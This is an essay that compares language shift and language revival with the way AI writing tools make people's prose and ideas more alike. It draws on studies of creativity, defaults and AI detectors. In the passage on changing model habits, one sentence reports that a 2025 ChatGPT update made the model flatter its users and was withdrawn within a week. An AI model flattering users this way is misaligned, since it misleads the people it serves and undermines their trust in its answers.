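De Swaan (2004), in *Endangered languages, sociolinguistics, and linguistic sentimentalism*, objects to the phrase "language death" because languages do not die as species do. Their speakers abandon them, usually for a more widely spoken language. This account recognizes speakers' decisions, as Ladefoged wanted. But people may switch languages because others are switching, so a mass shift is weak evidence that everyone wanted it. The Dutch Foundation for Literature, in its notice of *Words of the World*, describes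 the concentration on a few large languages as both rational and undirected.

### Switching models, or doing without

AI users can switch models far more easily than speakers can switch languages. Changing chatbots takes minutes and is often free, whereas learning German well takes years. But rival models give similar answers, so switching adds less variety than one might expect from the number of companies.

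Users can also ask for another style, by telling a model to be blunter or giving it ten of their old letters to imitate. This helps, but when Wenger and Kenett told models to be as bold as possible, the models' answers were still more alike than people's. Asking for only light edits doesn't always work either, because Abdulhai and colleagues found that even these can change a writer's meaning. They used small, cheap models, though, and the best ones may follow a request for light edits more closely.

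The remaining option is to write unaided. About a fifth of the people offered a chatbot in Abdulhai and colleagues' trial refused to let it write any of their essay. In a small earlier pilot, about half of those offered one ignored it or used it only for information and criticism. The participants weren't writing for an employer, so the trial shows only that a fair number of people will refuse to let a chatbot write for them when they have little to lose.

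In one respect, it is always easier for a writer to refuse AI than for a speaker to refuse a dominant language. A small language needs a community to survive, while an unusual prose style needs only one person willing to keep writing in it. The last speaker of Tayap will have nobody to talk to in it, but the last person to write English without AI could go on writing letters for life, and just as many people as before would be able to read them.

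### When the boss expects it

Employers can make AI harder to refuse. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that they were now expected to use AI reflexively. Teams that wanted to hire would first have to explain why AI couldn't do the work, and performance reviews would include questions about AI use. Because much of the company's work is code, an employee could use AI for that and still write every email without it, but refusing AI altogether would put a career at risk. One company's rules don't show how common such pressure is.

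Even where no rule requires people to use AI, refusing can put them at a disadvantage. If AI cuts the time it takes to write an email by a third, a colleague who uses it sends 30 in the time someone else takes to write 20. The slower writer's emails may be better, but a manager will first notice how many each person sent.

Readers may add to the pressure. Thejaswi and colleagues suggest that reviewers and institutions reward standard language because it is easier to follow and sounds fluent. Their measure of conformity does not distinguish a writer who likes the shared style from one who fears a bad review, and the loss of variety is the same if both conform by the same amount.

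Abdulhai and colleagues cite a study by Hao and others in which AI use was associated with three to five times the output and citations for individual researchers, while science as a whole covered fewer topics. Researchers therefore seem to have a strong personal reason to adopt AI even if it narrows the range of ideas they share. But Hao and colleagues counted AI tools of all kinds, including many data-analysis tools older than ChatGPT, so their result is weak evidence about prose. Some of the difference in output may also arise because ambitious researchers try new tools sooner.

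Refusing to use AI hurts some people much more than others. A native English speaker who gives it up loses some time, but a Korean chemist who does so may get a paper back with complaints about the English. De Swaan pointed out long before chatbots that native speakers get the world's common language without having to study it, while hundreds of millions of other people have to work hard to learn it. AI takes over some of that work, which is fairer. It also means that the people with the most to lose by refusing AI are often those whose writing differs most from the models' style.

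Some second-language writers have had reason to use AI to make their writing seem human. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-detection programs on 91 essays written for an English test for foreign learners. On average, the programs wrongly marked 61% of the essays as AI-written. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the share fell to 12%. A student whose school used one of these detectors would therefore have been less likely to be flagged after having ChatGPT revise their essay, though the sample was small and the detectors are now old.

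Writing skill also affects how freely people choose AI. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a survey by Picton and others in which students who had enjoyed writing before they used AI tended to add their own thinking to its output, while those who struggled with writing were more likely to use its text unchanged. Struggling writers may hand in worse work if they write unaided, so the freedom to refuse AI is worth less to them than to confident writers.

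### The button that is already there

Many people never choose an AI model, because it arrives in software they already use. In January 2025 Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to its home subscriptions for Word and other office programs, and raised the price. Subscribers could keep an older plan without Copilot. Australia's consumer regulator later sued Microsoft, alleging that the company had not made this option clear to about 2.7 million customers, who could find it only by starting to cancel their subscriptions. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds.

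Nobody has to press a button in Word, but research on search engines suggests that people often stay with whatever a company has set up for them. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment with 2,354 people. When they made Google users choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only about one percentage point, so most seem to have been using Google because they preferred it. But when the researchers changed the default from Google to Bing, many users never changed it back. Some had probably stopped noticing which search engine they were using.

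The same could happen with writing tools. If an email program starts to offer whole replies, people who would never have sought out a chatbot may start sending those replies. A similar experiment could turn the suggestions off for half of a large group and count how many of those people turned them back on. If few did, that would suggest that much of the use came from the default rather than a strong wish for AI text.

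Defaults also affect style. Someone who asks for a condolence letter without specifying a tone gets the one that the company's training has made standard. The company can change that tone for every user at once, and could decide to make it more varied. Most language shift is not under anyone's control in this way. No one designed the shift from Tayap to Tok Pisin, for example, and no one could have called it off.

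The nearest parallel among languages is Tanzania, where the state promoted Swahili to unite the country. That was a public goal that Tanzanians could argue about. AI companies set a default tone mainly to please each user, and similarity across users may be a side effect. So the companies have more control over the collective result than anyone in Gapun had, but they have not necessarily chosen it.

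### Does AI become more useful as others use it?

De Swaan's *A Political Sociology of the World Language System (1)* compares languages to industrial standards, which also become more useful as more people adopt them. A plug, for example, is useful only where there is a matching socket. But readers don't have to use AI to understand AI-written text, because it is in an ordinary language such as English or Korean.

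People who use an AI product benefit indirectly when others use it too. More customers bring the company more money and more conversations to learn from, which can lead to better models, and colleagues who use the same product can share tips. These benefits attract people to the product, but they don't make its usual style more useful to someone who writes in a different one.

In competitive writing, the advantage of using AI can shrink as more people use it. Suppose 100 people apply for a job, ten get an interview, and a letter written with AI is twice as likely to succeed as one written without it. The table shows one applicant's approximate chance of an interview.

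| | Nobody else uses AI | Everybody else uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant writes unaided | 10% | 5% |
| Applicant uses AI | 20% | 10% |

Using AI raises an applicant's chance by ten percentage points when nobody else uses it and by five when everybody else does. A language, by contrast, becomes more worth learning as more people know it. But when everybody else uses AI, an applicant who doesn't still sees their chance fall from 10% to 5%, and may feel they have no choice. When all 100 applicants use AI, each has the same 10% chance as before, though they may have saved some time and their letters may be more alike. As with monoculture, each person acts sensibly but the group gains little or nothing, whereas villagers who learn the national language can at least talk to more people.

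The pressure to write with AI could still grow as more people use it, if readers came to see other styles as careless. Job applicants would also have a reason to write like a model if recruiters used models to sort applications and those models favoured text like their own. AI would then be more like a language, because other people's use of it would affect whether a writer was listened to. But readers could also tire of the common style and begin to favour letters that don't sound like AI, which would give applicants a reason not to use it.

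The objection is still right that writers can refuse to use AI. Someone who writes without it loses no readers, and even a pushy employer is much less coercive than missionaries who ban an initiation. But the parents in Gapun were under no such threat either, and they didn't choose for Tayap to disappear. Similarly, people who accept a suggested reply to save a minute aren't choosing for everyone's replies to sound the same, so the fact that each of them chooses freely is no reason to think they would welcome the result.

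## What is lost, and can it be recovered?

Most people in Gapun don't seem troubled by the decline of Tayap, and few office workers will miss composing routine emails. How much a loss matters depends on what disappears and whether anyone could get it back.

### Grammar that few languages have

Some languages require speakers to show in the grammar of a statement how they know it, for example whether they saw it happen, heard about it or worked it out. English speakers can add "apparently", but they don't have to. Davis, a computer scientist who examined the usual reasons for preserving languages, uses this example to show what linguists gain from variety. He writes that if only one language existed, there would no doubt be lots of theories about why language had to be the way it is.

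*Grambank reveals the importance of genealogical constraints on linguistic diversity* (Skirgård, Haynie and colleagues, 2023) presents a database of up to 195 grammatical features for each of more than 2,400 languages, and finds that losing today's endangered languages would reduce grammatical variety much more in some parts of the world than in others.

Losing one language can reduce grammatical diversity more than losing another, which a count of languages doesn't show. Suppose a region has five languages. Three in one valley have almost the same grammar, a fourth on the coast differs a little, and the fifth, in the mountains, is the only one that marks how speakers know things. The loss of any one leaves four. But if a valley language disappears, two others with almost the same grammar remain, whereas the loss of the mountain language would remove a grammatical category from the region.

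Davis accepts the scientific argument but thinks it supports recording a language carefully, not the much more expensive work of keeping a community speaking it. Following that argument would also mean putting languages with unusual grammar ahead of those whose speakers most want to keep them.

He also says that a linguist recording a language has to decide whether an odd phrase belongs to the language or is one speaker's habit, and that such decisions tend to make the language look more regular than it is. Dorian found that neighbours in East Sutherland spoke Gaelic very differently, so recordings of one person would have missed much of the variety.

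### Remedies known in one language

Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte (2021) compiled 12,495 medicinal uses of plants from 236 Indigenous languages in North America, north-western Amazonia and New Guinea. More than three-quarters of the uses appeared in only one language. Most of the plants were not threatened, but most of the languages were, so the knowledge may disappear before the plants do. *Biocultural diversity and crop improvement* adds that outside scientists have trouble reaching such knowledge, especially when people pass it on only by speech.

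*The forest of knowledge under global change* draws on 76,390 published reports about native plants in Amazonia. About 57% of the reports come from 156 Indigenous languages, and 56% of those languages are threatened. The study assumes, as a worst case, that whatever people know in a language disappears with it.

The real loss is probably smaller, because a remedy recorded in only one language may be familiar to neighbours whom no botanist has asked, and people who change language can keep using a plant under a new name. But evidence from Papua New Guinea suggests that they often don't. *Language and ethnobiological skills decline precipitously in Papua New Guinea* tested students on local birds and traditional uses of plants. Their skill in their Indigenous language closely predicted how much they knew about both. Most local names for plants and animals have no established translation into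 Tok Pisin or English.

This knowledge can fade even where the language is healthy, according to the same study. Boys knew more about birds than girls did, probably because they were better hunters. Schooling, paid work and life in towns may therefore erode the language and the knowledge together, and saving one would not necessarily save the other.

Davis doubts that the argument applies to most languages. People in a little-known part of Amazonia may know things about plants that scientists don't, but this is much less likely for speakers of a dialect in a well-travelled part of Europe. He also quotes the writer Nikhil Krishnan, who points out that folk knowledge can be wrong, as when people counted whales as fish. The journalist Sophia Smith Galer takes the opposite view and sees languages as encyclopedias rather than dictionaries.

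Davis takes a case from another writer that supports both sides. In the 1950s, researchers at the drug company Eli Lilly studied folk remedies for diabetes made from the rosy periwinkle and isolated vinblastine, which doctors use against Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. The healers who used these remedies received none of the profits. Their knowledge was valuable in a way that nobody had expected, but people could also pass it on in languages other than the ones in which it had been kept.

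### Pele's excrement

Some people value a language because they believe it contains a distinctive view of the world. The linguist Suzanne Romaine gives the Hawaiian terms for sulphur as an example. The traditional term, *kūkae pele*, means "Pele's excrement", after the volcano goddess, and belongs to a family of terms that tie the natural world to the gods. The newer borrowing, *sulufura*, has no such connections.

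Davis asks whether this amounts to a different view of the world or only a colourful myth that people can tell just as well in English. Romaine explained it in English, but her readers learn it once as a curiosity, while a Hawaiian speaker could hear a reference to the goddess every time someone asked for a match.

Experiments have found that a person's native language affects thought, but usually only slightly. Russian has separate words for light and dark blue. In one experiment, Russian speakers told two blues apart 124 milliseconds faster when the blues had different names in Russian than when they shared one, and English speakers showed no such difference. Davis doesn't think effects of this size can justify the enormous work of preserving a language.

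Davis is more sympathetic to communities that regard their language as part of who they are. Some research links the use of an ancestral language to lower rates of suicide, drug abuse and unemployment in disadvantaged communities, though people who are already doing better may be keener to study it. People also don't always identify with the language their ancestors spoke. Davis's ancestors spoke Yiddish for centuries, but his school taught him Hebrew, and he doesn't regret missing Yiddish.

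His hardest question is whether we should weep at the passing of Chaucer's English, which was as different from any modern language as many endangered languages are. One answer is that Chaucer's English had descendants, and it changed slowly enough for each generation to talk to its grandparents. Some Chinese grandparents in Singapore, by contrast, share no language with their grandchildren. By that standard, changes that AI brings to English would usually be closer to what happened to Chaucer's English.

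### What disappears when writing grows alike

Some things are lost when a model drafts someone's letter, but the language keeps its grammatical categories, and the words the model avoids remain in the dictionary.

One loss is personal voice, as people who relied heavily on AI in Abdulhai and colleagues' trial recognised in their own essays. *Losing Our Voice?* (Robbins and Blundell, 2025) argues that people who avoid AI will also suffer. Once readers can't tell who wrote a text, they may distrust even sincere writing. They may also value it less because a machine can easily imitate it, and some people may stop writing because AI has set too high a standard. This is a philosophical argument, not a measurement, but the AI detectors wrongly flagged foreign learners' essays, which shows that people can be distrusted even when they wrote every word themselves.

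Readers also lose information about the writer, because AI rewriting hides some clues to age, politics and personality. Sourati and colleagues note that researchers also use language to diagnose and track mental illness. A doctor who reads a patient's AI-polished messages might miss a change that the patient's own wording would have revealed.

The range of ideas available to a group may matter most. Suppose ten engineers independently look for a flaw in a bridge design, and each has a 20% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If they all instead rely on the same model, which has a 40% chance of finding the flaw and gives them all the same answer, each engineer's chance doubles, but the group's chance falls to 40%.

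Real groups are less extreme, because people's ideas already overlap without AI and seldom match completely when they use it. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026) reports an average increase in similarity of about a third of a standard deviation across 19 studies. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a score measured with AI would exceed one measured without it about 59% of the time, rather than the 50% expected if AI made no difference. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), a longer report of the same analysis, found a stronger effect when people had to solve a specific problem than when they listed unusual uses for an object. This is concerning because committees and research teams mostly work on specific problems.

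### What people gain

A common language has large benefits. Davis quotes Krishnan on France, where the state used violence and humiliation to make speakers of Breton, Occitan and Basque use French. But a farmer from Brittany and a lawyer from Provence could then read the same newspaper and sit on the same jury. During the Revolution, the priest and politician Henri Grégoire argued that a republic could not flourish unless its citizens understood each other.

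But people can get those benefits by learning French and avoid the loss by still teaching their children Breton. The linguist David Crystal recommends that minority children grow up with both languages. This takes effort, since families have to keep using the smaller language and schools have to find time for it.

AI's benefits can similarly be separated from its drawbacks. AI can help a Korean chemist write English that reviewers accept. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment in which it improved the stories of less creative writers. The chemist can have correct grammar without the same opening sentence as every other paper, and the writers didn't all need to get their ideas from the same source. At present, people usually get the sameness along with the help because they rely on the same few models.

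### Three languages that came back

A language exists mainly in its speakers' ability to use it. If a linguist leaves only a list of 200 words, a descendant of the speakers can look up "dog" but can't work out how to say "the dog I would have bought if you had told me". A good grammar and many hours of recordings would help, but learners would still have nobody to tell them which sentences sound wrong. To pass the language on, they would have to raise children in a language they learned as adults. Many of the languages likely to disappear by 2100 lack even such records.

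One man in Chile taught himself Selk'nam about forty years after its last native speaker died, but according to Davis, no significant community seems to identify with the language. Cornish, which was extinct or nearly so by the end of the nineteenth century, now has about 500 fluent speakers and a few first-language speakers.

The best-known revivals began from much stronger positions.

| Language | People who can speak it | What the revival started with |
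|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | About 9 million worldwide | Many centuries of texts and prayers, which many Jews could read, but no native speakers |
| Māori | 213,849 in New Zealand (2023 census), 4.3% of the population | Older people who still spoke it, though few children did |
| Welsh | 538,300 in Wales (2021 census), 17.8% of those aged three and over | Families and whole districts that had never stopped speaking it |

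The census figures include anyone who reported being able to speak the language, so many of these people may rarely use it.

Hebrew is the only one of the three that came back after people had stopped passing it on as a mother tongue. It had an enormous written record. The Jews who settled in Palestine also came from many countries and needed a common language, so learning Hebrew let them talk to more people. Speakers of most endangered languages have the opposite incentive, because they can already talk to more people in the dominant language.

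In 1982 Māori communities began opening *kōhanga reo* ("language nests"), preschools where fluent elders spoke Māori with small children. Children could then learn the language even if their parents hadn't, but only while the elders were alive. The number of Māori speakers rose by 15% between 2018 and 2023. Welsh has official status and its own schools, but it had about 24,000 fewer speakers in 2021 than in 2011, mostly because fewer children and teenagers spoke it.

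### What revival did not bring back

Revived languages differ from the ones that were lost. Davis notes that Eliezer Ben-Yehuda and his collaborators had recently invented much of the Hebrew that people spoke in 1920, and the language has changed rapidly since. Many modern speakers also pronounce several pairs of consonants the same way, although the ancient spelling distinguishes them.

Schools can change a language too. More children now learn Basque, Irish and Hawaiian through school than at home. Romaine cites studies of these languages, and of Welsh and Ontario French, that found the versions children learned at school had lost distinctive features. The most irregular parts of a language take longest to learn, so they are often the first to weaken.

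The loss of variety can cause resentment. Romaine describes a conversation in which an elderly Breton speaker used the French name for a place, *Cornouaille*, and a student supplied the Breton name, *Kernev*, in such a strong French accent that it sounded more French than the old speaker's *Cornouaille*. In Galicia, rural people have objected to the standard Galician on television, which sounds bookish and foreign to them. The number of speakers can therefore recover while diversity within the language continues to fall.

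### Five days with ChatGPT

If AI affects only the texts it helps to write, its influence should end when people stop using it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested this with 61 students in *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024). On the first day, everyone listed unusual uses for an everyday object and invented features for a company's product without help. For the next five days, 31 of them did similar tasks with ChatGPT and 30 worked alone. On day 7, everyone worked without ChatGPT. In a follow-up survey on day 30, they were asked to list unusual uses for a sponge, again without ChatGPT.

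While the students had ChatGPT, their ideas were more novel and useful than those of the students working alone, but that advantage had disappeared by day 7. The table shows how similar the answers about everyday objects were within each group, with 1 as the maximum.

| | Always worked alone | Used ChatGPT on days 2–6 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Days 2–6, average | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Day 7 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
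| Day 30 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

On day 30 the gap was 0.06, almost half the average gap while the students were using ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues conclude that the gain in creativity was temporary but the sameness lasted.

The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The gap was twice as large on day 30 as on day 7, although an after-effect should fade. The result also rests on one question about a sponge. The researchers probably had less control over a survey than over a laboratory session, so a few students may have asked ChatGPT for answers. Another measure, the spread of the answers, showed no narrowing on day 7.

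De Rooij and Biskjaer also looked for after-effects across several studies and found signs of them. They compare the effect to fixation, a familiar finding in psychology in which seeing an example makes it harder to think of anything different. Another person's example can have the same effect. They told PsyPost that the evidence for after-effects was preliminary, and Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, adds that it comes from relatively few studies.

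So AI may leave traces for a few weeks, which is much less than losing a language. But the students had grown up without ChatGPT, so their experience is weak evidence of how AI could affect children who might use a model before they have learned to write unaided.

### The retreat of "delve"

Once people knew "delve" as a sign of AI, they began to say it less. By the last six months of Yakura and colleagues' data, its use was 15% below the expected level in science and technology podcasts, 30% below in business podcasts and 35% below in a sample of all kinds of podcasts. If people had only stopped hearing the word from ChatGPT, its use should have returned to the expected level. The fall below that level suggests that some speakers were avoiding the word, though the 35% figure could be anywhere from 7% to 57%.

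Words that attracted less attention have lasted longer. "Showcase", for example, has stayed above its expected level. "Underscore" has stayed common in CHI papers but became less common in science podcasts after ChatGPT's release, so a word can evidently spread through published text without people starting to say it.

Lee expects writers to gain more from writing differently as AI makes good writing common. Avoiding the words AI overuses is a poor way to do that, because if a thousand people all replace "delve" with "explore", their writing is no more varied than before. A backlash against AI writing could help more if it made readers value unusual ideas and phrasing.

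Companies can also change a model's habits. Yakura and colleagues found that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had a much weaker preference for "delve" than the early ChatGPT models. Tone can change much faster. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, then withdrew it within a week. Other habits have taken longer to change. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced only in November 2025 that ChatGPT would reliably leave out dashes for users who had asked it to.

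It may be harder to make different companies' models differ, and the convergence Patel and colleagues tracked gives little reason to expect the models to diverge without intervention.

Someone who dislikes the common style can still read letters and essays from before 2022 and learn from them. But old texts preserve styles better than skills, and people who never practise writing won't learn it just because good examples exist.

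### Which remedies work?

In the mathematical models, a personal AI preserves more variety because it learns from its owner. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built *PersonaMail*, an email tool based on a related idea. They first watched eight people write delicate messages with existing tools. Seven found menus of tones such as "friendly" too rigid or not expressive enough. One participant always replaced "I hope this message finds you well" with a personal greeting and wished the software would remember it.

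Their own tool asks about the writer's relationship with the recipient, lets the writer revise one part of an email at a time, and saves changes for later messages. In a test with 16 people, its drafts scored 5.81 out of 7 for quality, against 4.31 for drafts from an ordinary AI interface, and people found the work less demanding. These results show that people like personalised help, but not that it keeps their writing different, since emails could all improve and still become more alike.

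Making a model choose its words more randomly is a simpler approach, but it has worked poorly. Rios-Sialer cites research in which it added more incoherence than novelty. According to Dolan, models produced nonsense when Wenger and Kenett tried it. Changing the request seems to work better. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked models for several answers, with a probability for each, instead of one. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. But if a model offers five metaphors for time and every writer picks the river, their writing will be no more varied than before.

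Developers could also train models for variety, for example by choosing more diverse training data. Rios-Sialer describes such methods as early proposals and points out that someone has to decide which differences matter. Otherwise, a model could score well on some measure of diversity just by giving every user a different font.

People can also think before they consult a model, which requires only time. In an experiment with 60 people, those who used a model from the start had fewer original ideas than those who first worked alone (Qin et al., 2025, *Timing Matters*). This fits the other evidence that ideas converge mainly when people take them from a model. *Is AI making everyone's writing the same?* (Medzerian, 2026) describes how teachers at the University of Southern California encourage students to use AI in ways that stimulate their creativity. To test such methods, researchers could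 compare classes that use AI before a first draft with classes that use it afterward, then measure how much the students' unaided essays differ from one another a year later.

A small language community can build useful tools for its language if it still has enough speakers. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked people to record themselves reading phrases aloud. In ten days, about 2,500 people provided more than 300 hours of speech, which the broadcaster used to train a program to transcribe Māori. A community with only 50 elderly speakers could not collect recordings on that scale. It is also unknown whether such tools lead more parents to speak the language to their children.

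### Lessons from language policy

To assess whether a language is endangered, linguists look at whether children are learning it. The equivalent for AI is to look at how young people write without its help, because the share of AI text on the web can't show whether they have lost the ability to do so.

Schools can teach a skill without getting people to use it, as the Gaelic school on Skye did. A handwritten exam might likewise teach students to write for examiners without giving them a reason to write their own letters.

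Attempts to rescue a language can also reduce its variety. Romansh has five main dialects and about 40,000 speakers in Switzerland. In 1982 reformers introduced a unified written form, based largely on the biggest dialect, and speakers of the smaller ones were hostile to it. AI companies could repeat this mistake by designing a single "authentic" style for all their users, which would soon become as recognisable as the style it replaced.

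Bans on particular words have seldom worked well. Davis notes that Hebrew has changed radically despite its academy's efforts, though a Māori commission has had some success replacing borrowed words. Writers who remove "delve" and dashes from their work are taking much the same approach.

Crystal's advice seems more useful. He thinks a community should make its own decision about its language, but that outsiders should make sure it knows how that decision is likely to affect its descendants, who will have no say. A writing tool could similarly tell users that it had suggested the same opening to half of the people who asked for a condolence letter, though some would keep the opening anyway.

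Governments that punished children for speaking their language have a duty to repair the damage. It is harder to argue that the state should pay to preserve a style such as blunt letter-writing, because nobody has forbidden it and people gave it up for convenience.

Language policy can also work indirectly. In 1992, critics attacked the Academy of Mayan Languages for putting too much effort into a reforestation project. Its supporters replied that if the community became more prosperous, both the community and its language would gain prestige. The equivalent for writing would be to change what schools and employers reward. For example, if managers stopped counting emails, employees would have more reason to write their own.
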